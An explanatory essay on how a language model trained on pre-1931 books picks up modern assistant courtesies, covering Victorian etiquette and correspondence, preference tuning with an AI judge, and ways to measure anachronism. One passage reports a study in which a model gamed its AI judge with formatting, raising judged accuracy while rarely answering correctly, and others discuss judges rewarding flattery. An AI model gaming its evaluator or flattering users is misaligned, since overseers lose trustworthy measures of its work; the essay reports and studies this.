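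In the 1910s and 1920s, writers on business English campaigned against this style. They told clerks to write more as they spoke and to drop "esteemed favour", "beg to acknowledge" and "inst.", which wasted the typist's time and the reader's. The committee had already asked in 1859 for business letters in "brief and precise terms", with the details in exact order. The reformers added a more personal warmth. American textbooks taught the "you attitude", which meant presenting everything from the reader's point of view and showing him how he would benefit.

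The reforms may therefore have brought business letters closer in tone to the modern assistant, even as they removed the most elaborate courtesies. A letter of 1870 placed the firm respectfully below its customer, while one in the new style of 1925 could sound like a helpful acquaintance who had thought about the customer's needs. A corpus that ends in 1930 contains both styles, so a friendly, direct offer of help would be more surprising from a model with an 1875 cutoff than from talkie, although talkie often sounds older than its cutoff.

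Another precedent for the assistant's closing offer of help comes from the dinner table. A guest offering wine to his neighbour was to say "Sir, may I offer you?" The committee rejected "Will you take?" because it sounded like a drinking-saloon. Much like the assistant, the guest was politely asking permission to be of use, but either guest might make the offer to the other.

### Answers to correspondents

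Many popular magazines of the period answered readers' questions in a column headed "Answers to Correspondents". These columns are the period genre closest to a chatbot. Readers wrote to an editor they had never met, under initials or a pen name, and asked about law, medicine, cookery, grammar and love. The novelist Wilkie Collins, who read a batch of penny journals for an essay in 1858, was astonished that young women told the editor about worries they would normally have confided only to a mother or an elder sister.

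The format discouraged long courtesies. An editor might have to answer dozens of letters in a page or two of small print, and usually left out the question, so other readers had to guess it from the answer. Praise for the question would have taken up space and meant little to them. The editor also had a teacher's authority rather than a servant's position. *The Girl's Own Paper*, a British weekly founded in 1880, often judged a correspondent's handwriting as well as answering her question.

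Some editors were much warmer. In 1897 eight-year-old Virginia O'Hanlon wrote to the New York *Sun* to ask whether there was a Santa Claus. Before answering, the paper said that it was pleased to reply and greatly gratified to have her among its friends. So an editor could say he was happy to help, and flatter a reader a little, more than thirty years before talkie's cutoff. The answer opened with "Virginia, your little friends are wrong", which flatly contradicted her friends but gave Virginia the answer she presumably wanted.

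The *Sun* printed this reply as an editorial addressed to a child, not in a column of short answers, so it is a poor guide to how editors usually wrote. The sharpest snubs are an equally poor guide, because people tend to collect and repeat the funny ones. A fair estimate would require counting praise, sympathy and reproof across whole issues of several magazines, separately for legal, medical and personal questions. Limited space is a better reason to expect brief replies than any single example.

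Etiquette manuals gave their advice in a similar voice. Irwin P. Beadle & Co. first called people who did not know the rules "readily forgivable", but a few pages later called such ignorance inexcusable. The manual called laying one's hat on a bed "unpardonable" and turning up one's sleeves at table "gross in the highest degree". It cost ten cents and gave plain instructions that the reader could follow the same evening, without complimenting him on his wish to improve.

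Talkie can write in the same way. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* reproduces its answer to a question about how a gentleman should call on a lady and leave his card. The reply opened with the rule that he should call between two and six on weekday afternoons, then covered the card, the drawing-room and the proper interval between visits. It ended without thanking the user or offering more help. The details did not come straight from the Dime Book, which allowed calls at any time after noon and recommended staying for fifteen or twenty minutes. But this was a single sample exchange, on the subject most likely to make talkie write like an etiquette manual, and it may write quite differently when a user asks about Rome or describes a quarrel with her sister.

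## How training for dialogue introduces the modern manner

Talkie's builders had good reason to begin its conversational training with books like the Dime Book, since a model that learns to answer from an etiquette manual should pick up the manual's manner. Talkie's reply about calling on a lady suggests that it did. But a model cannot learn from a manual how to summarise a document or keep up a conversation, so the builders used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, for those skills. Levine and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out, but they consider some of it inevitable when an AI acts as judge.

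### Ready-made instruction data

The quickest way to turn a base model into a conversation partner is to fine-tune it on a public collection that pairs tens of thousands of requests with replies. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, has 52,000 pairs written by an OpenAI model. Fine-tuning on a collection of this size can take a few hours.

Levine and colleagues decided against such data because it would have given talkie modern knowledge, a modern style and modern expectations of what a chat assistant should be like. The expectations are the hardest to remove. A builder can delete every pair that mentions television and cut "Great question!" from the start of every reply. But a reply to a question about sleeping better might give five cheerful suggestions and offer more, all without using a word or fact from after 1900. Training on it would still teach the model that it owes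 any stranger a prompt, complete and friendly answer, a duty that the editor of a penny journal did not recognise.

Luo and colleagues object to modern examples on similar grounds. They argue that removing references to later events is not enough, because the choice and arrangement of words remain modern, and that asking a modern model to imitate old prose does not solve the problem either. They base this argument on how fine-tuning works, and some of the best evidence for it comes from a much smaller model than theirs.

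### Replies written by a modern model

If no suitable examples exist, a modern model can write them. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 learned to converse from replies that a modern model had composed freely. Mr. Chatterbox learned the same way, and Willison thinks this weakens its documentation's claim that it had no training inputs from after 1899.

The modern writer of a training dialogue chooses the wording and also decides what the user wants, how readily the other speaker helps and whether anyone takes offence. An instruction to sound Victorian mostly affects the wording. A reply that began "My good fellow, what a capital question!" would use only Victorian words, but it would still open by praising the question, as modern assistants often do.

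*Mr. Chatterbox (340M)* documents a course project that set out to replicate Venturella's model. The project trained a model of about the same size on British Library books from 1800 to 1899, then fine-tuned it on conversations that Claude Haiku, a modern model, had written in a nineteenth-century register. A hand check found that 11.7% of the training examples had still drifted out of that register.

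The project also put the same 25 prompts to several versions of its model and had a language model score the replies:

| Version | Replies in period register | Replies that responded to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned on single exchanges | 96% | 56% |
| Released version, fine-tuned on a cleaned mixture of conversations | 92% | 76% |
| After a further "behavioural" stage | 16% | 84% |
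| The further stage with a corrected learning rate | 96% | 64% |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. With the faulty rate, the further stage produced a model that sounded like a modern assistant in 21 of 25 replies. With the corrected rate, only one reply fell outside the period register. The strength of the training therefore mattered a great deal, as well as the examples. The most responsive fine-tuned version was also by far the most modern, which is a problem for anyone who wants a period model to be useful.

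Most of the other differences in the table are too small to trust, since two replies are enough to move a score by 8 points. The scores also measure register in general, so they do not show how many of the modern replies praised the user or apologised.

Builders also influence a model's manner by choosing which examples to leave out. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes a variant of GPT-1900 fine-tuned on 32,489 conversation pairs, after its builder had removed strong opinions, political positions and moral judgements that did not suit the period. The variant was a starting point for models that would reason about physics, where editorial comment was no help. Removing out-of-period judgements guards against anachronism, but removing strong opinions may introduce it, because nineteenth-century print was full of them and a conversation partner who has none resembles a cautious modern assistant.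 This reticence does have some precedent in the period's manners, since the Dime Book warned readers against airing their opinions loudly in company.

### Talkie's examples from period books

For the first stage of talkie's post-training, Levine and colleagues drew requests and replies from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette and letter-writing manuals, dictionaries, encyclopedias, cookbooks, and collections of poems and fables. Among them were *Henley's Twentieth Century Formulas* (1914), a book of practical recipes, and *How to Behave and How to Amuse* (about 1895), a parlour guide. The regular structure makes these books easy to convert. A dictionary's headword can become a question and its definition the reply, and a recipe's title can become a request for the method.

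Replies of this kind, such as recipes and encyclopedia entries, hardly refer to the person asking. They contain no thanks for the question and no apologies if the reader disagrees. If anything, this stage should have made talkie brisk and impersonal. The letter-writing manuals are an exception because they are full of compliments and humble closings, but these are part of letters the user might want to send and are not addressed to the user.

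However, talkie got little practice in conversation from reference books. Each entry answers a single question, so the books had no examples of shortening a passage supplied by the reader or answering a question that depends on earlier ones.

### Preference tuning with a modern judge

To teach these skills, Levine and colleagues generated a new set of prompts that asked talkie to summarise documents, answer direct requests for information and continue longer conversations. They then trained talkie on these prompts with preference tuning, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. On prompts held back from training, the judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. On talkie-lm, their page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the developers write that the purpose of this stage was to improve instruction-following in chats, and they do not mention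 charm or warmth.

Talkie probably did become better at doing what users asked. But Claude Sonnet both judged the replies during training and gave the ratings, so the rise may also reflect Talkie learning to write replies that Claude Sonnet rates highly.

The training method was direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023. It assumes that a judge chooses as if each reply y to a request x had a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y). The larger the gap between two rewards, the more reliably the judge picks the better reply:

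P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training tries to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from a reference model, normally the model as it stood when preference tuning began. For talkie, that would be the version already fine-tuned on old books. A number called β sets the penalty for moving away. The best possible compromise has an exact form:

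π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives a reply, and π*(y | x) is the reply's probability at the optimum. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the optimal probability is proportional to the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β).

Solving this equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every reply to a given request, so it cancels when the judge compares two of them. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the model's own probabilities into the formula for the judge's choices and never calculate a reward separately. This gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

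L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

π_θ is the model in training, y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the rejected reply, and E is the average over all judged pairs. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Talkie's builders used the online version of the method, in which the model writes new replies for the judge throughout training.

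### How a slight preference becomes a habit

An invented example shows how exp(r/β) can change the frequency of a rare courtesy. Suppose that 0.5% of a model's replies open with praise before preference tuning. When two replies differ only in this opening, the judge picks the one with praise 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. Suppose also that β is 0.1, a common setting.

The odds of praise then rise by a factor of exp(0.5 / 0.1) = e⁵, or about 148. They start at about 0.005 to 1 and end at about 0.75 to 1. At the optimum, praise therefore opens about 43% of replies, other things equal, even though it had little effect on the judge's decisions.

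The result is very sensitive to both the judge and β. All the figures below are invented too, and start from the same 0.5%:

| How often the judge picks the praising reply | β | Replies that open with praise at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 3.6% |
| 62% | 0.2 | 5.8% |
| 62% | 0.1 | 43% |
| 38% | 0.1 | 0.003% |

Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, and Levine and colleagues do not give their value of β, so these figures are not estimates for talkie. Replies also differ in many ways. A judge that gives slightly higher scores for praise may give much higher scores for correct answers, and the useful replies may happen to be the plain ones.

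In online training, a habit can also spread faster as it becomes more common. The model learns about praise from a comparison only if one reply has it and the other does not. About one pair in a hundred differs this way when 0.5% of replies open with praise, and nearly half do when 43% of replies open with it.

The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a judge can only encourage what the model already sometimes writes. A model trained on old books can already write "an admirable question," a phrase from schoolrooms and novels, and preference tuning could make it say this to nearly everyone without introducing a phrase from 2026.

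### What AI judges favour

The clearest sign of the judge's preferences in talkie is the listicle habit that Levine and colleagues saw in the earlier 7-billion-parameter version. Old manuals and cookbooks already contained plenty of numbered points. The judge probably turned a form that talkie had used occasionally, for recipes and rules, into its usual way of answering.

An answer's layout can mislead a judge. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, on factual questions, with GPT-4o judging its answers. On a separate set of questions, the model's judged accuracy suddenly jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the right answer. The model had learned to use a format with headers, bullet points, bold type and the label "Key context:" that GPT-4o kept accepting.

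This happened in one training run, and the other models and reward combinations the researchers tried behaved normally. It therefore shows how far a judge can go wrong but is little evidence of how often that happens. Those questions had definite answers. Judging how well a reply to an open request follows instructions is more subjective, so style can influence the rating more.

There is less evidence about flattery itself. In 2025 Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. Preference models, which developers train to predict which reply people will prefer, chose the exaggerated version over the original more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from people's in about 40% of cases. The first figure is close to the invented 62% above, but it averages over five features, so flattery alone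 may have had a weaker effect. Preference models also differ from a general model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to act as a judge.

Another bias could lead AI judges to favour the modern manner even if they don't favour praise. In 2024 Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores than people did to text that was more predictable to the judges, whether or not the judges had generated it. A modern model has been trained on a lot of assistant prose, so a reply in that style should be more predictable to it than one in the style of a penny journal.

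In a comparison that fits this pattern, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose between replies from GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM to 376 requests that a model of the period could plausibly answer. It chose GPT-1900 in 53.5% of cases against one variant of TypewriterLM and 58% against the other, although TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters. GPT-1900 had learned from a modern model's free replies, while TypewriterLM had learned from replies restricted to the vocabulary of old source passages. The judge may have favored the more modern manner, or equally may have favored fuller answers, which are easier to write without such a restriction.

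Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge, could even favor replies without praise. Anthropic had already instructed Claude 4 not to begin by complimenting a question. If later training led its models to rate such openings lower, the judge would have made them rarer, as in the last row of the table of invented figures. There seems to be no published measurement of whether this judge favors praise, sympathy or offers of help when the rest of the reply is the same. The listicles show that the judge's preferences changed talkie, but the effect on talkie's courtesy is still a guess.

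### Practice conversations with Claude Opus

Preference tuning left some minor flaws in talkie's conversation. Levine and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 and talkie converse, and fine-tuned talkie on conversations chosen by rejection sampling, which means generating many candidates and keeping only those that pass a test. They do not specify the test or which side of the conversation Claude took, though it presumably played the user.

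If it did, talkie was mostly learning from its own replies, but selecting among them could still change their manner. Suppose, in another invented example, that 5% of talkie's conversations ended with an offer of further help, and that these were twice as likely to pass the test. After one round of selection, offers would appear in about 9.5% of the selected conversations. This increase is much smaller than the 148-fold increase in the earlier example, but the selection acts on whatever habits preference tuning has already strengthened.

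Claude's messages can also introduce the modern manner. When Claude plays the user, it may thank talkie for each answer, call the answer fascinating and ask a friendly follow-up question, all of which invite a courteous reply. Such conversations would give talkie far more practice in exchanging pleasantries than any cookbook, even if talkie wrote all of its own replies.

The finished model seems old-fashioned to some people. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares using it to talking with an educated gentleman, and Breen had a similar impression. Both were responding mainly to voice and vocabulary, where the influence of the old manuals should be strongest. A model with that voice could praise every question and still sound like an educated gentleman for the first few replies.

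### The wording of the conversation itself

A trained model still adapts to the text it is given. The user's messages, and any developer instructions that precede them, can therefore introduce a modern manner for one conversation without changing the model's parameters.

Some developers explicitly ask for charm. *Violet 1B4 Chat* (Zakarth, 2026) presents a model with about 1.4 billion parameters that plays Miss Violet Hartwell, a young lady of Kensington in 1899. Its training text comes mainly from 1800 to 1899, with synthetic examples for the chat format. Each conversation begins with a "Card of Particulars", in which Violet describes her manner as "delightful, attentive, and witty". The model also writes a line about her mood before every reply. Her propriety may come from Victorian books, but if she is attentive to every stranger, the card is enough to explain it. Talkie runs without any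 such text, so its users' wording matters more to its manner.

Breen's experiment with verse showed that the phrasing of a request can change the period that talkie imitates. Luo and colleagues found that phrasing can also affect performance on a test where models choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the scenes in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The base version of TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0% after the rewriting, while the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's base model barely changed, from 51.2% to 52.3%. Modern wording therefore seems to put some period models at a disadvantage but has little effect on talkie, and the test did not measure manners.

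*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that one speaker can pick up another's style. Tian wanted to know whether customers could tell if a company that resells access to AI models started a conversation with the expensive model they had paid for, then quietly switched to a cheaper one. In eight-turn conversations, one model answered the first four messages and a second model, which could see those replies, answered the rest. Tian then ran the second model's replies through a classifier trained to recognise different models.

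The second model began to write like the first. On average, its fifth-turn reply moved 6.5 logits towards the first model on the classifier's scale. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so this shift multiplies the odds by nearly 700. The effect was still present six turns after the switch, and it was strongest at the start of a reply, where an assistant usually puts its praise.

Tian then changed the earlier replies to find the cause. Having another model restate them in its own words reduced the shift by 2.7 to 4.3 logits, depending on the model. Rewriting them in a third model's style made the new replies more like that model's. Direct copying could not explain the effect, because when DeepSeek took over, only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in its replies had appeared earlier in the conversation. Bullet points and other formatting explained some of the shift, especially when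 a company's cheaper model replaced its more expensive one.

Models differed greatly in how easily they changed. When the first replies came from an open model that Tian ran locally, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved 4 logits towards it and GPT-6.1 Sol only 0.2. The local models moved by 6.8 to 12.9 logits when they took over. Talkie is closer in size to these local models, so it may change as easily, although Tian tested no period model.

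These results suggest that one reply in the modern manner makes talkie's next reply more likely to be modern too, and that testers should not judge its manners from a single long conversation. Tian changed the assistant's earlier replies and kept the user's messages the same, so the results support the influence of the user's wording only by analogy. The experiment did not test what happens when a user writes "Hey, quick question!" instead of "Pray inform me".

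A modern request does not always produce a modern reply. Willison asked talkie for an SVG, an image written as code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. Talkie dated the picture to 1860, described the bird on its saddle and added that pelicans sometimes fished on horseback along the Rhine. It did not praise the request or offer to draw another.

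## Telling a modern courtesy from a period one

Most of a modern assistant's courtesies had a counterpart in English between 1800 and 1930, but the counterpart often served a different purpose. Validation has two rows in the table, one for expressing sympathy and one for calling a person's feelings reasonable.

| Assistant move | Nearest period form | Usual purpose of the period form | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
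| Praising the question | "Your inquiry is a very sensible one" | Encouraging a pupil or a younger person | Present but rare |
| Sympathising with a feeling | "Pray accept my sincere sympathy" | Consoling someone after a death or serious loss | Common, with another function |
| Calling the feeling reasonable | "Your distress is very natural" | Comforting a friend or relative | Present but rare between strangers |
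| Announcing willingness | "I shall be happy to be of service" | Obliging an acquaintance or keeping a customer | Common, with another function |
| Apologising for a correct answer | "I beg your pardon" | Excusing a jostle, or introducing a contradiction | Absent |
| Offering more help | "Assuring you of our best attention at all times" | Closing a business letter | Common, with another function |

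These verdicts rest on manuals, letters and a few corpus counts, and a larger count could overturn some of them. The verdict on praise is the least certain, because there seem to be no figures for how often Victorian teachers or editors praised a question. The verdict on apology applies to the act of apologising, not to the phrase, which was very common. In an argument, a gentleman who said "I beg your pardon" was often about to disagree, as in "I beg your pardon, sir, the battle was in 1815", whereas an assistant that says "I apologise for the confusion" is usually about to give way.

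### One question answered three ways

Suppose someone asks, "My sister has not answered the letter I sent her a month ago. Should I write again?" The question would have made as much sense in 1880 as it does now. The three replies below were written for comparison and do not come from a real model or magazine.

| Writer | Constructed reply |
|---|---|
| Modern assistant | "That sounds really painful, and it makes sense that you feel hurt. A month of silence can mean many things, so I'd send a short, warm note with no blame in it. Would you like help drafting one?" |
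| Magazine editor, about 1880 | "ANXIOUS.—Write again, and briefly. Letters miscarry and people fall ill. Do not reproach her until you know that she had the first. Your handwriting is careless." |
| Contaminated period model | "Your solicitude does you great credit, and it is most natural that you should feel wounded. A month's silence may proceed from many causes, and I would counsel a short and affectionate letter, free from reproach. I should be most happy to assist you in composing it." |

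The replies all give the same advice. The third has the vocabulary of 1880, but it follows the modern assistant's plan almost sentence by sentence. It approves of the feeling, gives the advice gently and ends by offering to write the letter. It even assumes the user feels hurt, which the user did not mention.

An affectionate aunt in 1880 could still have written nearly all of this reply to her niece. It is odd only because it comes from a stranger, and because the same model might write just as tenderly to a man asking about drains. The tester needs many replies, to different people and on different subjects, to find out whether it does.

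### Why word lists fail

A filter that looks for words coined after the cutoff would let "I should be happy to assist you with this excellent question" through, since every word in it is old. Luo and colleagues used a far stricter list when they prepared training replies for TypewriterLM. They accepted a reply only if every word in it belonged to

V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the source passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". A reply drawn from a passage on soap-making could hardly praise the user under this rule, because the passage would lack the words. A passage from a school story might contain both "excellent" and "question", however, and the list alone would not stop a writer from putting them together.

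A phrase can be modern even when all its words are old. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, compares two explanations of why blood flows. A medical textbook of 1888 has "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a present-day model wrote of "the primary driver of blood flow". All the words in the second phrase existed in 1888, but "primary driver" is rare before 1960. The meanings also differ slightly, since "real cause" implies a single cause and "primary driver" allows for others. Courtesies can differ in the same way, as when "a very proper question" expresses approval of the asker's conduct, while "a great question" implies that he has an interesting mind.

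When a courtesy is anachronistic, the reason is usually how often it appears, where it appears, whom it addresses or what it is for. Victorian books will contain some praise for questions, but a model that begins every third reply with such praise uses it more often than they do. If the phrase comes from a schoolmaster who has just heard a clever pupil, a model that opens a reply to an unknown adult with it has changed both its position and its addressee. The purpose has also changed, from encouraging a particular child to making a customer feel welcome.

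Linguists who study old apologies have already met this difficulty. Jucker (2019), in *Speech act attenuation in the history of English*, distinguishes what an apology does, the expressions people use to perform it, and the words they use to talk about apologies. A search for "apologise" in old letters will therefore find people discussing apologies that others owe them, and miss apologies that contain no set formula. *Apologies in French and English* gives the example of a latecomer who blames a traffic jam, proposes another appointment and promises to be on time. Each of these can help to make an apology, but only the explicit formula ("sorry", "pardon me") is regular enough for a computer to search for.

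Conventional formulas such as "your obedient servant" and "your esteemed favour" tend to produce false positives, both from word lists and from modern readers. Warmth is not a reliable sign of modernity either. In *Politeness in the history of English*, Jucker discusses the common view that English moved from positive politeness towards negative politeness, and finds support for it in several case studies. If that view is broadly right, open approval should sometimes be more typical of older text than of newer text.

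False negatives occur when a model phrases modern reassurance in old-fashioned language. *Language Log's ChatGPT cat wound healing conversation* reproduces a modern example. A user said that people probably learn about healing wounds more from experience than from research. ChatGPT replied "I totally get that" and then repeated the user's point at greater length. A period model could write, "I enter entirely into your sentiments, for in such matters experience is a better instructor than books." This version drops the slang, but it still begins by agreeing with the user and presents the user's own remark as an insight.

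Breen makes a similar criticism in Res Obscura of modern chatbots that play Abraham Lincoln. Such a model adds some nineteenth-century diction, he writes, but "underneath the top hat it remains a 2026 chatbot". He thinks talkie's voice is considerably better because its corpus shaped it. His criticism could still partly apply to a model that learned its vocabulary from old books but learned what makes a good reply from an AI judge.

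### Counting a move in dated texts

The most direct test compares how often a move occurs in the model's replies with how often it occurs in old texts of the same genre:

R = (k_m / n_m) / (k_c / n_c)

Here k_m of the model's n_m replies contain the move, and k_c of the n_c texts in the dated corpus do. An R of 1 means that the two rates match. An approximate 95% interval comes from

ln R ± 1.96 × √(1/k_m − 1/n_m + 1/k_c − 1/n_c)

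Suppose, with invented counts throughout, that 36 of a period model's 400 replies to requests for advice open by praising the question. The result depends heavily on what the tester compares them with:

| Texts | Number | Opening with praise | Rate | R for the model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies | 400 | 36 | 9% | |
| Magazine answers to correspondents | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 30 (13 to 71) |
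| Letters of advice between relatives | 500 | 40 | 8% | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) |

The model praises questions about thirty times as often as the magazines do, but its rate is ordinary for the family letters. The magazines are the better match because their editors, like the model, were answering strangers. But editors were also short of space, which would have lowered their rate and raised R. Letters in which solicitors, clergymen or seedsmen answered inquiries from strangers would make a useful third comparison, if enough of them survive in print.

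No old genre matches exactly, because none contains answers to twenty-first-century questions. But the tester can give the model questions that period readers asked, in their original wording, then repeat them in modern English to see whether the rate changes.

Large dated corpora already exist, including the linguist Mark Davies's Corpus of Historical American English, which holds about 406 million words from the 1810s to the 2000s. Fiction makes up between 48% and 55% of every decade, so a change in a phrase's frequency is unlikely to come merely from a change in the share of novels. But so much fiction makes the corpus less suitable for this test, because characters who compliment each other in a novel know each other's rank and history. The tester would have to pick out the texts in which someone answers a stranger, then have people label the moves by function without knowing which texts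 came from the model.

### Comparing the tuned model with its base

Counting works poorly for rare moves. If post-training makes a compliment a hundred times more likely, from one reply in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a sample of 400 replies will probably contain none. The model's own probabilities would still show the change. For a courteous opening c after a request x, the test calculates

Δ(c | x) = log π_tuned(c | x) − log π_base(c | x)

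where π_tuned and π_base are the probabilities that the tuned model and its base model give to the opening. Each is the product of the probabilities of the opening's successive tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over those tokens.

A positive Δ alone proves little, because post-training makes almost any sensible reply more likely. The tester therefore needs a plain opening p as a control:

D = Δ(c | x) − Δ(p | x)

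Suppose the base model assigns the courteous opening a log-probability of −14 and the plain one −8, and the tuned model assigns them −7 and −4. The courteous opening has gained 7 and the plain one 4, so D is 3. The odds of courtesy against plainness have therefore risen by a factor of e³, or about 20.

If the comparison model is the one from just before preference tuning, then at the optimum D equals the difference in reward between the two openings divided by the penalty β. In the earlier invented example, D would be 5.

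Anyone with enough computing power can try this on talkie. *talkie-lm's talkie 13b* offers the base model and the conversational version for download, along with a base model of the same design trained on modern text. The modern model would help show which openings were already less likely in the old corpus. The page does not list a version between the fine-tuning on old manuals and the preference tuning, so D for talkie would combine the effects of the Dime Book and Claude Sonnet.

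The choice of openings also matters. "Great question!" may score low simply because its idiom is modern, so the test should include period wordings such as "Your inquiry is a very sensible one", and several of each kind. Longer openings nearly always have lower probabilities. Luo and colleagues met the same problem when they measured how surprising historical events were to their models, and they divided by length:

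bits per byte = −log π(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

The same adjustment allows a fairer comparison between a three-word compliment and a twelve-word one. Format is harder to equalise because a tuned model is trained to respond in a chat, while a base model here is trained to continue a page of a book. The tester should therefore try both models in both formats.

Underwood and colleagues suggest using probabilities in a similar way to study manners themselves. A researcher could take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how its probability changes with the stated date, country or genre. They do not think any model they tested is reliable enough for this yet. Talkie's base model did best when they scored models by the probabilities of given answers, but on constrained writing questions it ranked an authentic answer first only 24.9% of the time. So D can show how far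 post-training moved talkie from its base, but the base is only a rough guide to what people wrote.

### Classifiers for date and machine authorship

A classifier can also learn to estimate when someone wrote a passage, or whether a person wrote it. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) used the first kind to date text generated by two language models. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-1914, a small model they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, to continue in the same style passages from books published between 1905 and 1914.

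The researchers compared the spread of estimated dates with that of the real books, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example of period prose and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. But the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 period passages. By this measure, a modern model with a little extra training was at least as convincing as one trained on no modern books.

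People were harder to fool. In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 passages about subjects that people understood differently in 1914, such as beri-beri or sunrise on the moon. Expert readers saw four answers to each question, one from a period book and three from models, and had to pick the real one:

| Source of the answer | Times readers picked it as real | Share |
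|---|---|---|
| Book of 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

Random guessing would have given each source 25% of the choices. Readers clearly preferred the real text, but they still mistook the fine-tuned model's text for it nearly a third of the time.

Judging one passage at a time had worked much less well. Three experts had first marked single answers as plausible or anachronistic for 1914, and agreed 79.4% of the time. Much of that could have been luck, because they called most answers plausible. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

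κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa of 0.554 implies that raters would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance. We should expect similar trouble when raters judge whether a lone compliment sounds modern. A better design would show them a model's reply beside real replies from period magazines and ask which one does not belong.

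### The Chronologic benchmark

Underwood and colleagues drew on this experience to build Chronologic, a much larger set of 866 questions based on 187 sources from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, newspapers, textbooks, trial records and novels. Each question comes with a description of its context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or an Indian historian writing in 1922. The model has to supply a fact or a missing clause for some questions, and write a short passage or a line of dialogue for a character for others. These writing tasks can test manners directly, since a young person in a novel of 1850 should speak to a parent in a particular way.

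Claude models judge the substance of the answers, and two smaller classifiers score the style. One estimates when a text was written. Underwood and colleagues trained it on 66,000 human-written passages, 2,000 from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s. Because it often makes mistakes, they compare its estimates for the answers with its estimates for genuine passages. If an answer is meant to read like 1880 and the classifier dates it to 1907, they look at its errors on genuine passages of similar length from within ten years of 1880. The answer's percentile among those errors shows whether being 27 years late is unusual.

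A model whose style perfectly matched the period would produce percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. W measures how far the actual percentiles depart from that even spread, and W₀ is the average departure that samples of real period prose show by chance. The date fidelity score is

f = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

W reaches its maximum of 0.5, giving a score of 0, when every answer looks later than all the genuine passages or every answer looks earlier than all of them. A score of 100 means the classifier's errors on the model's answers look like its errors on real prose.

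The second classifier estimates whether a passage is authentic human writing. Underwood and colleagues trained it on period prose and on imitations by a range of models, talkie among them. On imitations by models it had not seen in training, it was right about 90% of the time. They turn its estimates into a score of 0 to 100 in much the same way. Some of the results follow, with positive errors meaning that the answers looked too modern:

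| Model | Date fidelity | Average error in years | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 54.4 | +30.2 | 32.6 |
| Talkie, tuned for conversation | 87.7 | +12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | +27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 98.9 | +2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | +4.0 | 23.7 |

### What talkie's scores leave open

Post-training made talkie's answers match their intended dates much better. The 95% interval for its date fidelity score was 50.0 to 59.3 before post-training and 82.4 to 92.4 after. Given Claude's part in the post-training, someone worried about modern influence might have expected a worse match.

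The improvement has at least two explanations unrelated to courtesy. Talkie's base model writes prose that looks 30 years too modern on average, perhaps because more of its corpus comes from the later decades. Fine-tuning on manuals from as early as 1859 could have pulled its style back towards the middle of the century. That shift would fit Breen's finding that the conversational version usually placed itself around 1860, and it would reduce the average error even if talkie were no better at distinguishing 1850 from 1920.

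The tuned model may also follow the context in the question more closely. When told to write like a fashion columnist of 1871, a model tuned to follow instructions will more often try to do so than a base model, which can drift away from the instruction. Talkie's score for the substance of its written passages rose from 12.6 to 32.9, which supports this explanation. This evidence is weaker because Claude Sonnet 4.6 trained talkie, and related Claude models judged the passages. The style scores don't have this problem because they come from the separate classifiers.

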